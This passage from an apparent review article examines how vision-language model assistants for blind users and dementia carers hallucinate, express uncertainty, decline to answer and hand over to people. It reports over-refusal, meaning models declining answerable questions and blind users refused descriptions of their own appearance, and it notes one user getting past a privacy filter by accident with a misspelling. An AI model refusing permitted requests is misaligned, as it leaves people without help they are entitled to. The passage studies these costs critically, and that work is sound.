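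With only the original message, people accepted wrong moves as often as correct ones. Expressions of doubt helped a great deal when the researchers added them to moves they knew were wrong, which no real product could do. When they used the model's own uncertainty instead, acceptance of wrong moves fell by 7 percentage points compared with the description alone, but acceptance of correct moves fell by 19. Expressing doubt helps only if the model is less confident when it is wrong, and on these moves its confidence was no better than chance at separating right from wrong.

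The precise description reduced the acceptance of wrong moves by 21 points without making people reject more correct ones. A home assistant could similarly report "a long, dark object with a lid, possibly a remote control". The lid would give the son a reason to doubt that it is a remote control. But this is an inference from a puzzle, and a description helps only if the model gets the object's features right.

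Some interviewees in Alharbi and colleagues' study thought confidence ratings would save time, while others expected the extra information to interrupt them. Tone of voice might convey doubt without adding words. In *Toward Effective Communication of AI-Based Decisions in Assistive Tools*, Akter, Swaminathan and Kapadia (2024) played recordings of confident and doubtful actors to 151 visually impaired people. The listeners recognised confidence or doubt more accurately at up to 1.5 times normal speed than at higher speeds. This limits the method because many blind people listen to speech faster than that.

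Changing the speed itself may work better. In *Using Confidence Scores to Improve Eyes-free Detection of Speech Recognition Errors* (2024), slowing the audio only where a speech recogniser's confidence was low helped listeners detect 12% more errors, in relative terms, than slowing all of it. An assistant could similarly slow down when reading out a dose recognised with low confidence, although the experiment did not test descriptions of objects.

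### When the answer reaches someone else

The people in these experiments could at least compare the answer with what they knew, which someone with dementia may not be able to do. If she gets a reminder to take pills she has already taken, the best evidence against it is her own memory of taking them, which she has lost. She may take a second dose because the reminder seems more reliable than her memory. None of the experiments above included people with dementia, so they don't measure how often this would happen, but she would probably catch fewer errors than Hong and Kacorri's participants did.

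A distant carer has a good memory but can't see what happens. If the evening summary reports that his mother took her pills after breakfast, a son can't check by touch and has no reason to doubt such an ordinary event. He is in a similar position to the people who judged puzzle moves from messages alone. They were sighted but still accepted 78% of the wrong moves, so overtrust isn't limited to blind users. Participants in the diary study also generally trusted the information, and Gonzalez Penuela and colleagues describe the text-reading errors as subtle and hard to notice.

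Seeing the board reduced the acceptance of wrong moves to 30%, which suggests that carers would benefit from a picture or clip beside each claim, though they would still have to open it. The mother may be better able to notice the mistake if her memory is good, because she knows what she did that morning. But she can't correct a summary that is sent only to her son.

Too many false alerts can cause the opposite problem, in which the carer stops believing true ones. The evidence for this in home monitoring is weak. The founder of the ELLO camera company said that carers start to ignore constant motion alerts, but he gave no figures and sells a competing product.

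The effect could still be large. Suppose the son in the earlier pill example, where most alerts were false, grows tired of them and follows up on only four in ten, without knowing which are true. His mother misses two doses a month and the system detects 90% of them, but he would act on only 36%, or about 0.7 doses a month. Perfect detection would raise that to only 40%, but if fewer alerts were false, he might check every one.

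## Can a model be made to guess less?

Developers can change how a model picks its words, retrain it, or withhold answers that seem unreliable. Retraining has the largest effect. In *When Visual Evidence Is Insufficient*, Suresh, Dayal and colleagues (2026) retrained one small model to decline 95% of unanswerable questions, up from 35%. But most of the benefit disappeared when He and Chen tested their own trained model on unfamiliar kinds of questions. The best-known methods for changing how a model picks its words help even less, and some make hallucinations more common.

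### Subtracting what the model expects

Leng, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Mitigating Object Hallucinations in Large Vision-Language Models through Visual Contrastive Decoding*, tried to remove the part of an answer that comes from the model's prior. Their method runs the model twice for every word, once with the real image *v* and once with a copy *v*′ covered in random noise. If a word scores well even with the noisy copy, the score probably comes from expectation, so the method subtracts it:

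$$s_{\text{new}}(y) = (1+\alpha)\, s(y \mid v, x) - \alpha\, s(y \mid v', x)$$

Here *s* is the score the model gives a word *y* before converting scores to probabilities, *x* is the question, and *α* sets the strength of the correction. With *α* = 1, the usual setting, the new score is twice the real-image score minus the noisy-image score. The numbers below are invented.

| | "remote" | "medicine" |
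|---|---|---|
| Score with the real photo | 2.0 | 1.5 |
| Score with the noisy copy | 2.2 | 0.4 |
| New score | 1.8 | 2.6 |

If these are the only two candidates, the uncorrected model gives "remote" a probability of 62%. After the correction, "medicine" leads with 69%.

The correction works only if the photo holds more evidence than the noisy copy. If the container is a 14-pixel smudge, the two rows of scores will be nearly the same, and "remote" will still score highest. The method also can't detect whether the prior was right. If the object was a remote and the scores matched those in the table, it would turn a correct answer into a wrong one. Because it always produces a name, it doesn't help the model abstain.

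Leng and colleagues reported gains of up to 7.4 points in F1 on POPE, without any retraining. *OPERA* (2023), from the same month, describes a method that keeps several candidate sentences at once, penalizes those that lean too heavily on a few words already written, and can go back to choose different words. The penalty contributed more to its results than going back did. Both methods became standard comparisons, and *Segmentation-Based Attention Entropy* still used them that way in March 2026. *ClearSight* (2025) reports that the second run in contrastive decoding greatly slows the model and that the subtraction can make its text less coherent.

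### Where the gains came from

Leng and colleagues compared their method with random sampling, in which the software draws each word according to its probability. Their method also discards any word less than a tenth as likely as the top word. In *The Mirage of Performance Gains*, Yin, Si and Wang (2025) argued that this cutoff explains much of the improvement, because it pushes sampling towards greedy decoding, which always picks the most likely word. They attributed the rest of the gains on POPE to a crude shift of all the answers in one direction.

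*Rethinking the Effectiveness of Contrastive Decoding in Mitigating Hallucinations in MLLMs* (Bendre, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) tested this on captions. The table shows the share of captions that mention an object that isn't in the image.

| | LLaVA-1.5 | Qwen2.5-VL | InternVL3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random sampling | 57.4% | 31.2% | 33.5% |
| Visual contrastive decoding | 57.2% | 28.8% | 33.5% |
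| Random sampling with only the safeguard | 53.4% | 23.5% | 29.7% |
| Greedy decoding | 50.0% | 22.8% | 29.4% |

The safeguard without the subtraction did better than the full method on all three models, and greedy decoding did best. When the researchers replaced the subtraction with random numbers of similar size, LLaVA's rate was 51.4%, again lower than with the full method.

The study also examined what happens inside LLaVA-1.5 on 9,000 POPE questions. The model wrongly answered "yes" about an absent object in 257 cases, and contrastive decoding pushed 96.5% of those answers further towards "yes". It pushed correct "yes" answers only slightly harder on average. The model's middle layers held information about whether the object was present, but the noisy run held much of the same information, so the subtraction largely cancelled it out. This analysis covers one model from 2023, though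 the caption results cover newer ones.

### Fewer hallucinations or fewer objects?

A model can also lower its hallucination rate by describing less. In *Does Playing it Safe Count as Faithfulness?*, Fazli, Mansouri and colleagues (2026) tested six corrections on three seven-billion-parameter models and counted both the real and the absent objects mentioned. Mentions of the two rose and fell together, with a correlation of about 0.7 on both caption tests. A caption that omits the sofa arm can't misname what is on it, but it also can't help someone find her pills there.

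Two of the six methods reduced hallucinations without losing real objects, and both come from Fazli's own group. On questions about fine visual detail, the kind needed to read a label or tell two boxes apart, only 2 of the 18 combinations of model and method improved accuracy by more than a point, and most made it worse.

Correcting every word can also introduce errors into an accurate answer. *Mitigating Hallucination in Vision-Language Models through Barrier-Regulated Adaptive Closed-form Steering* (2026) gives an example in which a method that strengthens attention to the image added a giraffe statue and a boat to a correct caption.

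### Correcting only when something looks wrong

In *HALMES*, Hu, Lu and colleagues (2026) try to avoid this damage by applying the correction only when the model seems about to hallucinate. They had models describe 5,000 COCO photos, found the nouns that named absent objects, and recorded how each model had spread its attention over the image, the prompt and its own text just before each noun. Attention was more scattered before hallucinated nouns. They trained a small network to recognise this pattern. As the model generates text, the network checks the most recent words and triggers contrastive decoding when the risk looks high.

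The next table gives the share of Qwen3-VL-8B's captions that mention an absent object, for five versions of contrastive decoding.

| Version | Applied at every word | Applied when HALMES triggers it |
|---|---|---|
| VCD (the original) | 35.4% | 31.8% |
| M3ID | 35.8% | 30.0% |
| AVISC | 38.8% | 29.0% |
| SID | 37.4% | 31.8% |
| Self-Aug | 31.2% | 30.6% |

HALMES improved all five corrections, but the comparison with the uncorrected model matters more. That model hallucinated in 33.6% of captions with random sampling and 30.8% with beam search, which follows several likely sentences at once. All five corrections did worse than beam search when applied at every word, and with HALMES the best was only 1.8 percentage points better than beam search. Most of HALMES's benefit on this model came from undoing the harm of correcting at every word.

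The timing of the correction seems to matter. HALMES switches it on for about 70% of words. When Hu and colleagues instead corrected a random 70% of words in a test on 100 photos, an average of 36.9% of captions contained a hallucination, compared with 32.4% with HALMES. In most settings, HALMES fixed around 60% of the answers that constant correction had made worse, but it also worsened some that constant correction had improved. Results were mixed on a second caption test, where, on Qwen3-VL, two of the five versions hallucinated more often with HALMES than without it.

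### Training on pairs of answers

Preference training retrains the model on examples that each contain an image, a question, a preferred answer and a rejected one. *Context Blindness in DPO* (2026), for instance, prefers an answer without hallucinations and rejects a hallucinated one. For the sofa-arm photo, the preferred answer might be "A long, dark object with a lid, possibly a medicine container" and the rejected one "A remote control".

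The most common method, direct preference optimisation (DPO), compares the model in training, *π*, with a frozen copy of its earlier self, *π*₀. As in the formula that *HII-DPO* (2026) starts from, training raises the modelled probability that the preferred answer *y*⁺ beats the rejected answer *y*⁻:

$$P(y^+ \succ y^-) = \sigma\!\left(\beta \ln\frac{\pi(y^+)}{\pi_0(y^+)} - \beta \ln\frac{\pi(y^-)}{\pi_0(y^-)}\right)$$

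The function *σ* turns any number into a probability, and *β* sets how strongly the comparison counts. At the start, the two copies are identical, so the probability is 50%. If training doubles the chance of the preferred answer and halves that of the rejected one, the probability with *β* = 1 rises to *σ*(ln 4), or 80%.

A model learns only from the difference between the two answers in a pair. If the preferred answer is always the vaguer one, the model can satisfy the formula by becoming vague, without looking at the photo any more closely. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) similarly argue in *P²-DPO* that many existing pairs don't depend on the image, and that many contain answers the model in training didn't write, so they may correct mistakes it wouldn't make. In their method, the model generates its own pairs, which target close perception and robustness.

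### Training on questions that have no answer

Preference pairs can also teach a model to decline to answer. Suresh and colleagues trained three small models on 10,000 examples. They used DPO, two related methods (ORPO and SimPO), and supervised fine-tuning, in which the model imitates good replies. They then asked the models 900 new questions that the images couldn't answer. The table shows how many questions the models declined without being told that they could.

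| Training | InternVL3-2B | InternVL3-8B | Qwen2.5-VL-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 13.9% | 26.6% | 34.7% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 87.7% | 90.3% | 94.9% |
| ORPO | 83.9% | 87.3% | 94.2% |
| DPO | 40.4% | 31.1% | 88.7% |
| SimPO | 20.0% | 27.7% | 38.9% |

The highest figures need some discounting. Up to a third of the replies mixed a refusal with an attempt to answer, such as "I can't tell from this photo, but she has taken her pills". A relative in a hurry might remember only the second half. In addition, about a third of the 900 questions were subjective or philosophical, and a model can learn to decline those from the wording alone.

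To check whether the models had become too cautious, the researchers asked them to describe each of the 176 test images. None refused, and scores on a general test of academic questions didn't change significantly. But a model can usually describe an image even when it can't make out some details, so this check doesn't show whether the trained models would still read out a dose that was small but legible.

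Adding one sentence that asked the untrained models to refuse when the image lacked evidence achieved part of the effect of training, raising refusals by 19 to 45 percentage points. Moving that sentence from before the question to after it lowered refusals by about 8 points for the two InternVL models but raised them by 15 for Qwen, so an app developer would have to test the prompt again with each new model.

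He and Chen found that models often represent internally that a question can't be answered, yet answer it anyway. Their method, Rep2Act, trains the model to write a marker for "answerable" or "unanswerable" before its reasoning and reply, and penalises replies that contradict the marker. On their own test, where half the questions are unanswerable, the three-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-VL correctly chose whether to answer or decline 86.3% of the time, up from 56.7%.

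The trained model answered ordinary questions almost as accurately as before. Its accuracy on TextVQA, which asks about text in photos, went from 79.6% to 79.3%, and its scores on two other tests changed by similarly small amounts. On two sets of unanswerable questions built by other researchers, it chose correctly 56.8% and 55.4% of the time, only about 4 to 5 points better than before training. These scores are close to the 50% expected from chance, though He and Chen describe them as effective generalisation. The model seems to have learned mainly what unanswerable questions look like in one dataset.

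### How sure is the model?

A developer can also leave the model unchanged and show its answer only when some measure of confidence is high enough. The simplest way to measure confidence is to ask the model how sure it is. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) reports that text models with three to nine billion parameters state near-maximum confidence more than 90% of the time, whether they are right or wrong.

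Training can bring a model's stated confidence closer to its actual accuracy on average. *VL-Calibration* (2026) reduced the average gap between the two from 0.421 to 0.098 on Qwen3-VL models. A model that gave 90% confidence but was right 48% of the time would have a gap of 0.42. But a small gap doesn't make the stated confidence useful for a particular photo. A model that is right 60% of the time and gives 60% confidence for every answer has no gap, but its confidence doesn't help anyone tell its right answers from its wrong ones.

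*The Mirage of Calibrated Confidence* (2026) found signs of this problem by altering the content of a model's reasoning and checking whether its stated confidence changed. When the visual part of the reasoning was altered, confidence barely changed in about 40% of cases before the VL-Calibration training and in 82% to 90% afterwards. So the training brought stated confidence closer to actual accuracy on average, but made it depend less on what the model had written about the image.

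Another approach is to ask the same question several times and measure how far the answers agree. Semantic entropy first groups answers that mean the same thing, so that "remote" and "TV remote" count together, and then computes

$$H = -\sum_{k} p_k \ln p_k$$

where *p*ₖ is the share of answers in group *k*. If ten attempts produce six remotes, two phones and two medicine containers, *H* is 0.95. If all ten say "remote", it is 0, the lowest possible value. A strong prior can easily produce ten identical wrong answers, so agreement exposes a wavering guess much better than a steady one. On He and Chen's test, semantic entropy separated answerable from unanswerable questions with 68% to 69% accuracy, which was better than nothing but well short of Rep2Act. On the two outside sets it reached only 52% to 53%.

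### Setting the threshold on known answers

Whatever the measure, a developer has to set the threshold it must reach before the model answers. The developer can run the model on photos with known answers and choose the lowest threshold that keeps mistakes rare enough. Conformal prediction is a family of methods that do this with a statistical guarantee.

Suppose a developer has 1,000 labelled photos of household objects and wants at most 5% of the answers the model gives to be wrong. She fixes four thresholds in advance and accepts a 10% chance that the procedure approves an unsafe one. She divides that chance equally, allowing 2.5% per threshold, which determines the upper limits in the last column.

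| Answer only above | Photos answered | Wrong answers | Error rate | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 900 | 135 | 15.0% | 17.5% |
| 0.80 | 600 | 30 | 5.0% | 7.1% |
| 0.90 | 400 | 10 | 2.5% | 4.5% |
| 0.95 | 250 | 3 | 1.2% | 3.5% |

The threshold of 0.80 meets the target in this sample, but the true rate could be as high as 7.1%. She chooses 0.90, the lowest threshold whose upper limit is under 5%. At that threshold, the system declines 60% of photos.

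Real systems sometimes have to withhold even more. Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Look Again Before You Abstain*, applied this kind of threshold to LLaVA-1.5's claims that particular objects were present, half of which were false. They measured confidence by how much the model's probability for a claim fell when a black image replaced the photo. To keep errors below 5%, the system had to withhold 82% of claims, or 86% with the full statistical guarantee. LLaVA-1.5 is an old model, and one that better separates true claims from false ones would withhold fewer.

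### When the photos change

The guarantee holds only if the photos users send come from the same distribution as the labelled ones. Suppose 900 of the developer's 1,000 labelled photos were clear and 100 were blurred, and the model was equally likely to answer for both kinds. Her blind users send a different mix of clear and blurred photos, so the guarantee does not apply to them.

| | Clear photos answered | Of these, wrong | Blurred photos answered | Of these, wrong | Overall error rate |
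|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labelled set: 900 clear, 100 blurred | 360 | 2 | 40 | 8 | 2.5% |
| In use: 400 clear, 600 blurred | 160 | 0.9 | 240 | 48 | 12.2% |

The model and the threshold are the same, and the model is still wrong on 20% of the blurred photos it answers. But many more of the photos it answers are now blurred, so its overall error rate is more than twice the promised limit. The system still answers 40% of photos, so a developer who monitored only that figure would not notice the increase in errors.

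Even when the mix of photos stays the same, the guarantee applies only to the average over all photos. A user whose hands shake and blur nearly every photo would get a wrong answer one time in five from a system with a valid 5% guarantee. A separate threshold for blurred photos would help, if the software can detect blur and the developer has enough labelled examples.

Changing the software also breaks the guarantee. Xu and colleagues let their system zoom in on crops of the image and raise its confidence in a claim if a crop supported it. When they kept the old threshold, the error rate exceeded the target in all 300 random splits of the data, because the crops also raised confidence in false claims. Recalculating the threshold with the crops included restored the guarantee. With a target error rate of 10%, the system could then make 32% of claims instead of 23%.

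### Tests on blind people's photos

Most of these results come from standard benchmarks. Researchers tested contrastive decoding, HALMES, and Xu and colleagues' thresholds mainly on COCO and similar collections of photos taken by sighted people. Suresh and colleagues used a benchmark of unanswerable questions, and He and Chen wrote their unanswerable questions for an existing set of carefully described photos. None of these experiments used recordings from a home camera.

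Some newer work uses VizWiz, the collection of blind people's photos and questions. *HalluPrism* (2026) tests several signals of uncertainty on 4,319 VizWiz questions. *Lost in Contrast*, by Zhang and colleagues, tests a decoding method on VizWiz and on photos of restaurant dishes, with a different reason to abstain in each. On VizWiz, the model should abstain when people judged that the photo lacked the answer. On the dishes, it should abstain when it doesn't rank the right name first and also fails in ten separate attempts. With a medicine box, a model may need to abstain for either reason, because the label is unreadable or because it doesn't know the product.

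Karamolegkou and colleagues used blind people's own videos to test an instruction to abstain, which made two of their seven models too cautious.

### The cost of declining too often

*VisionTrap* (2025) shows that a high refusal rate can be misleading. LLaVA marked 96.7% of the unanswerable questions as unanswerable, more than GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 or Gemini Flash, but it also marked almost all the other questions that way. Other models decline at the wrong times. On questions about spatial relations in *Seeing Isn't Knowing* (2026), no model both abstained in more than 55% of the cases where it should have and was right in more than 55% of its abstentions.

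Even a fairly accurate model would refuse many answerable questions. *Vision And Text Transformer For Predicting Answerability On Visual Question Answering* (2026) describes a version of VizWiz whose validation set has 2,937 answerable questions and 1,382 unanswerable ones. A model that classified 86% of each group correctly would decline 1,189 unanswerable questions but also 411 answerable ones, so about a quarter of its refusals would be mistakes.

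How much this matters depends on what the user can do next. The threshold rule from Kalai and colleagues treats a refusal as costing nothing, but a refusal can leave a blind person with no way to read a label. If a right answer is worth 1, a wrong one costs *c* and a refusal costs *a*, the model should answer when its chance of being right, *p*, satisfies

$$p - c\,(1-p) > -a \quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad p > \frac{c-a}{c+1}$$

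If misreading a soup label carries a penalty of 4 and a neighbour can read it instead, so that refusing carries no penalty (*a* = 0), the model should answer only when it is more than 80% confident. If nobody is there and refusing carries a penalty of 1, the threshold falls to 60%. For a dose of medicine, where a mistake might carry a penalty of 99, the same change lowers the threshold only from 99% to 98%. A single threshold for every question will therefore be too strict for soup labels or too lax for medicine.

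Blind users already encounter unnecessary refusals, mostly because of privacy and safety rules. In the diary study by Gonzalez Penuela and colleagues, one participant was repeatedly refused when asking about gender or eye colour, while two others got descriptions of their own appearance. Another accidentally got past the filter with a misspelling. A participant in *Before, I Asked My Mom, Now I Ask ChatGPT* (2025) complained that descriptions are less helpful when they leave out who is in a photo or what the people look like. If an app refuses to read a medicine label, the user may ask a relative, wait for a volunteer or take the medicine anyway. Nearly half of the people Garg and colleagues surveyed mostly or almost always rely on AI to read those labels.

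A refusal is more useful when it gives the true reason, because the user then knows whether another photo would help. A user who is told that her photo is too dark, when her thumb is covering the dose, will turn on a lamp and get the same refusal again. Models can be right to decline and still give the wrong reason. He and Chen tested a method that makes the model begin every refusal with a fixed apology. With this method, the model chose correctly between answering and declining 81% of the time, but only 26% of its replies gave a correct answer or a valid reason for declining, compared with 30% for the untrained model.

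## What can the rest of the system do when the image is not enough?

When a photo doesn't show what is in a medicine box, an assistant can tell the user where to point the camera, ask a question, check another sensor or bring in a person, rather than just decline to answer. Each of these options takes time or reduces privacy, and some give better evidence than others.

### Guiding the camera

Google announced Guided Vision in September 2026 and launched it on 1 October as a mode of the Gemini Live assistant. Keverenge (2026) reports in *Gemini Live's camera just became much more useful for accessibility* that the mode may give spoken prompts to pan right, tilt down or step back. Suggested uses include finding a dropped earbud or an item in a crowded cupboard.

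Google had two earlier tools of this kind. It announced one in *Gemini Live*. That tool highlights objects on the phone's screen, so it doesn't help someone who can't see the screen. The other, Guided Frame, gives cues while the user takes a still photo and signals when the subject is in view, according to Google's *Use accessibility features with your Camera app*.

Google trained Guided Vision with the help of Aira. Digital Trends' *Guided Vision brings Gemini real-time visual assistance for accessibility* reports that the work drew on tens of thousands of hours of visual interpretation and more than 1,000 testers. ETV Bharat's *गाइडेड व्हिजन* (2026) notes that the launch included no accuracy figures, so it is unclear how many wrong answers the spoken cues prevent.

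If cues turned every badly framed product photo that Garg and colleagues tested into a clean one, GPT-4.1 would gain about 15 percentage points on those photos. This suggests a rough upper limit on how much cues could help. Cues about direction would help less with photos blurred by a shaking hand.

Spoken guidance also works only if the model detects that the view is poor, so it helps more with obviously bad photos than with confident mistakes. If the model mistakes a medicine container for a remote control and doesn't detect that anything is missing from the image, it will report a remote control and give no instructions. The Czech technology site SMARTmania warns that Guided Vision can confidently describe something that looks different in reality.

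### Taking more than one view

A second photo from another angle may show a label missing from the first. *More Views, More Problems?* (Tavella, Drinkwater and Cangelosi, 2026) tested how much extra views help, using the same kind of robot-arm photos as Tavella's earlier study of real tools and 3D-printed objects. The researchers scored captions of each object, seen from above and from many other angles, against a person's description.

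With Qwen2.5-VL, the best of the other views scored higher than the view from above for up to 70% of the real objects. In one case, the model changed "metal tongs" to the correct "metal tweezers". But the researchers picked the best view by comparing every caption with the person's description, which a phone doesn't have.

Taking several photos helps much more if the app can tell which caption is good. If each of five photos has an independent 60% chance of producing a good caption, the chance that at least one caption is good is 1 − 0.4⁵, or about 99%. An app that picks one of the five captions at random is still right only 60% of the time.

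The average score across all the angles was often lower than the score for the view from above. Tavella and colleagues attribute this to combining noise from poor angles. But their formula averages the scores of separate captions, so it measures the score a robot can expect if it picks an angle at random. This suggests that a blind user's second photo, if taken from a random angle, could easily be worse than the first, and that advice on which side to show matters.

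The researchers also had GPT-4.1 merge the captions into one description. The merged description was generally better than the caption from a random angle but worse than the one from the best angle. Merging improved "red and yellow pliers" to "insulated combination pliers", but it also turned several poor captions of a printed wing nut into a "Black three-blade boat propeller". GPT-4.1 received only the captions at this stage, so it couldn't check its description against the photos.

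By Bayes' rule, extra views should help when they are independent. In the earlier example, a blurred shape on the sofa arm left the odds at 5 to 1 in favour of a remote control, even though a medicine container was four times as likely as a remote to produce that shape. A second, independent view that favoured medicine just as strongly would lower those odds to 5 × 1/4, or 1.25 to 1, and a third would make them about 3 to 1 in favour of medicine. Three frames from the same wall camera wouldn't have this effect, because they share the same angle, distance and lighting.

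Software can also zoom in on the existing photo without asking the user to do anything. This raised accuracy in Vohra and Xu's tests, but developers who add it need to reset their confidence thresholds.

### Barcodes and clarifying questions

A barcode is often a safer way to identify a product than its printed name, because it contains a check against misreading. The last digit of a standard 13-digit product code is chosen so that

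$$d_1 + 3d_2 + d_3 + 3d_4 + \dots + 3d_{12} + d_{13}$$

is a multiple of 10. Misreading any single digit breaks this rule, and the scanner rejects the code. Some double errors get through, such as swapping two neighbouring digits that differ by 5. A vision-language model that misreads "200 mg" as "100 mg" has no comparable check, because both are plausible doses.

A barcode identifies the packaging, not what is inside it. It doesn't help with a loose pill or a weekly pill organiser, and it doesn't include the dose the user's doctor prescribed.

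Sometimes the photo is clear but the question is ambiguous. If two boxes are on the table and the user asks "What is this?", a sharper photo won't show which one she means. The assistant could ask whether she means the box nearest her hand. Dai and colleagues found that models rarely ask such clarifying questions unprompted.

A useful question can be answered without sight and separates the likely candidates. "Does it have buttons or a lid?" would distinguish a remote control from a medicine container, while "Is it long?" would not. This works for someone holding the object, but not for a son at work who is checking what is on his mother's sofa, because he can't touch it.

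### What can show that someone took a pill?

A better picture of the container helps only a little with the son's question about his mother's pills. You and Zhou (2026), in *Designing Automation Boundaries for Trustworthy Smart Medication Support*, warn that people may mistake evidence that someone accessed medicine for evidence that they swallowed it. They list newer devices that record more than a camera can, including dispensers, smart cups and a dock that logs who removes medicine and when. The table compares some possible sources of evidence.

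| Source | What it can show | What may still have happened |
|---|---|---|
| Camera | She handled a container or moved her hand to her mouth | It was another medicine, or she ate a sweet |
| Contact sensor on the lid | The lid opened at a certain time | She closed it again without taking a pill |
| Dispenser | The machine released a dose | The pill is still in the tray or in her pocket |
| "Did you take your pills?" | What she remembers or chooses to say | She is thinking of yesterday |
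| "How many pills are left in your morning pillbox?" | How many are there now, if she counts correctly | She dropped the missing pill |

None of these proves that she swallowed anything. They still differ in how well they detect a missed dose.

Suppose, as before, that she should take 30 doses a month and misses two. A lid sensor registers an opening for 99% of the doses she takes. It also does so for 20% of the doses she misses, because she opens the container and then gets distracted. In an average month, the sensor registers no opening for 0.28 of the 28 doses she takes and 1.6 of the two she misses. If the system sends an alert each time, 85% of its alerts (1.6 out of 1.88) are correct.

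The camera system in the earlier example detected 90% of missed doses instead of 80%, but only 39% of its alerts were true. The difference comes from the assumed false alarm rate, which was 10% for the camera and 1% for the sensor. A low rate is plausible for a sensor because it moves with the container from room to room. But if she transfers her pills to a weekly organiser, the sensor will report a missed dose every day.

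A system can reduce the risk of misunderstanding by recording only what it measured. The son can see what the evidence is from the entry "Container opened at 8:10", whereas "Medicine taken at 8:10" adds a conclusion that the sensor can't support.

### Asking instead of watching

The pillbox question comes from Lai, Black and colleagues (2025), in *Caregiver-in-the-Loop AI*, a study of reminders for people with early-stage dementia, who may tap "done" without having done the task. The researchers designed a system in which GPT-4 writes a follow-up question, a carer approves or changes it, and GPT-4 then rates the reply as a high, medium or low concern.

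Two people who had cared for relatives with dementia helped design the questions. They recommended asking about something the person can observe, because a question like "What did you eat for breakfast?" relies on memory. For the same reason, "Is the stove knob in the off position?" is better than "Did you finish cooking?" Questions about observable things can also help a camera system, because a clear photo of an open pillbox can show whether this morning's compartment is empty.

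Lai and colleagues tested the system on 64 reminders from an earlier study of two pairs, each a carer and a person with dementia. They left out medication reminders to avoid the risk of incorrect health advice, so the results don't show how well the system would check on pills.

GPT-4, not people with dementia, answered the questions. It wrote three replies to each, one indicating that the task was done, one indicating that it wasn't, and one that was ambiguous. It then rated 187 of the 192 replies correctly, or 189 when it also received background information about the people. The real task is probably harder, since the same model wrote the replies and rated them. GPT-4 also had trouble with answers such as "I don't remember", which are likely to be common in dementia care.

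In one of the three remaining errors, the person hadn't yet called a radiology department to get on its cancellation list, and GPT-4 rated this a medium concern when the researchers considered it high.

The researchers also simulated feedback from carers by rewriting the three worst questions in each of the two sets of reminders and giving GPT-4 the new versions as examples. Scores for those six questions rose by an average of 4 points out of 12. Some of that gain may be due to chance, because questions chosen for their low scores tend to score higher when a model writes them again. Lai and colleagues ask whether the system would reduce carers' work or just have them check the software instead of the tasks.

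### Finding the bottle

The system can also get a better view by moving the camera. In *Assist-As-Needed*, Gangaraju, Inaparthy and colleagues (2025) adapted Pepper, a humanoid robot, to help people with dementia find and take their medicine. The robot drives to a place where the pill bottle might be, turns its head from side to side and checks the images for the bottle. If it doesn't detect one, it tries the next place. When it finds the bottle, the robot points to it and GPT-4o gives spoken instructions.

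To recognise the bottle, the robot uses a specialised object detector instead of a vision-language model. The researchers trained the detector further on 1,200 of their own images. This is a practical way to handle rare objects.

Twelve healthy adults tested the robot in a university lab. With its guidance, they found the bottle in 29.7 seconds on average, compared with 91.8 seconds when they searched by themselves and could ask for spoken hints. They rated both tasks as very little work, and the guided one as slightly less.

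The comparison favours the robot in two ways. Everyone did the unguided search first, so they knew the room better the second time, although the researchers moved the bottle and rearranged the objects around it. The robot also drove towards a location that the researchers had marked as a likely place for the bottle. In a real home, someone would have to mark all the likely places, and the robot might have to visit several.

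The task ended when the participant opened an empty bottle. The study therefore shows that a robot can help healthy adults find a container faster, but not that it helps people with dementia take their medicine. The buttons for starting and stopping a voice recording confused several participants and could be a greater obstacle for the intended users.

### Who should confirm the record?

Once a system has recognised a medicine, it can ask the user to confirm before recording a dose, record the dose and offer an undo button, or record it without asking. A lab study by You and Zhou compared these three options using containers that were empty or held placebos. Participants took a dose on time, responded to a reminder about a late dose, and picked up the wrong medicine.

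The study had 53 participants, of whom 32 tried all three versions. The table shows their average ratings out of 5. The figures for trust and control come from the 27 people who answered all of those questions.

| | Confirm first | Record, with undo | Fully automatic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust and reliance | 3.86 | 4.00 | 3.72 |
| Autonomy and control | 3.86 | 4.01 | 3.14 |
| Safety and reassurance | 4.22 | 4.09 | 3.22 |
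| Interruption (higher is worse) | 3.06 | 3.31 | 2.62 |
| People who ranked it first | 12 | 17 | 3 |

Participants liked the automatic version least, even though it interrupted them least. They ranked the other two versions only slightly differently, and the difference was not significant.

The 11 older adults who were interviewed had different preferences from the overall ranking. Five preferred the fully automatic version, three preferred confirmation and three preferred undo. People who liked the automatic version mentioned poor memory, weak eyesight and trouble pressing small buttons, so each request for confirmation was another task for them. Eleven people are too few to establish what older adults in general want, but the overall ranking may not reflect the preferences of the people who need this kind of help most.

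You and Zhou recommend automating low-risk routine actions, letting users undo routine but important records, such as doses taken, and requiring confirmation for rare, high-risk actions, such as a change of prescription. Some people who preferred full automation still wanted to confirm unusual cases.

The study measured what people liked, not how many errors they caught. All three versions used the same recognition process, and the researchers did not test its accuracy. Confirmation and undo both depend on the user noticing mistakes, which people often miss. If someone takes the wrong pill, undo can correct the record but can't reverse taking it.

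### When to hand over to a person

In 2025, Aira tested an AI assistant built on Project Astra, a Google research prototype. According to Aira's *Introducing Project Astra*, a trained human interpreter monitored every call and could step in if something went wrong, and the user could ask for a person at any time. Google DeepMind's *Project Astra* also promises testers live professional oversight.

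This arrangement can catch errors that the user wouldn't notice, but it is expensive because a person has to follow every call, including those the AI handles well. Semafor reports that Aira has trouble finding qualified interpreters and plans to lower its prices because AI costs less than people. Those savings depend on people supervising only some calls.

Handing over to a person only when the user asks is cheaper. Be My Eyes users can reach a volunteer this way after an AI description, and Aira users can ask a human interpreter to check the AI's description of a photo through Aira Verify. But users have to suspect a mistake before they ask, and they often don't. A model could start the handover itself when its confidence is low, but this would miss errors it makes with high confidence.

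A Be My Eyes volunteer usually answers within seconds, which is often less time than it takes to retake a photo and listen to a new description. The loss of privacy may be a greater drawback than the delay. Braille Monitor (2025), the magazine of the National Federation of the Blind, describes a human agent as "silently present" in Aira's trial. Testers also had to agree to share session data, although Aira excluded calls that contained prescription details or other sensitive information.

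Other people may see the information even if the user relies only on AI. According to SMARTmania, Google uses video and audio from Gemini Live to improve its services only if the user agrees, but it does use transcripts, and human reviewers may read some of them. If the assistant reads a diagnosis aloud, the transcript will include it. Users can turn off the activity history, but Google still keeps new conversations for up to 72 hours.

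### Working out the cheapest option

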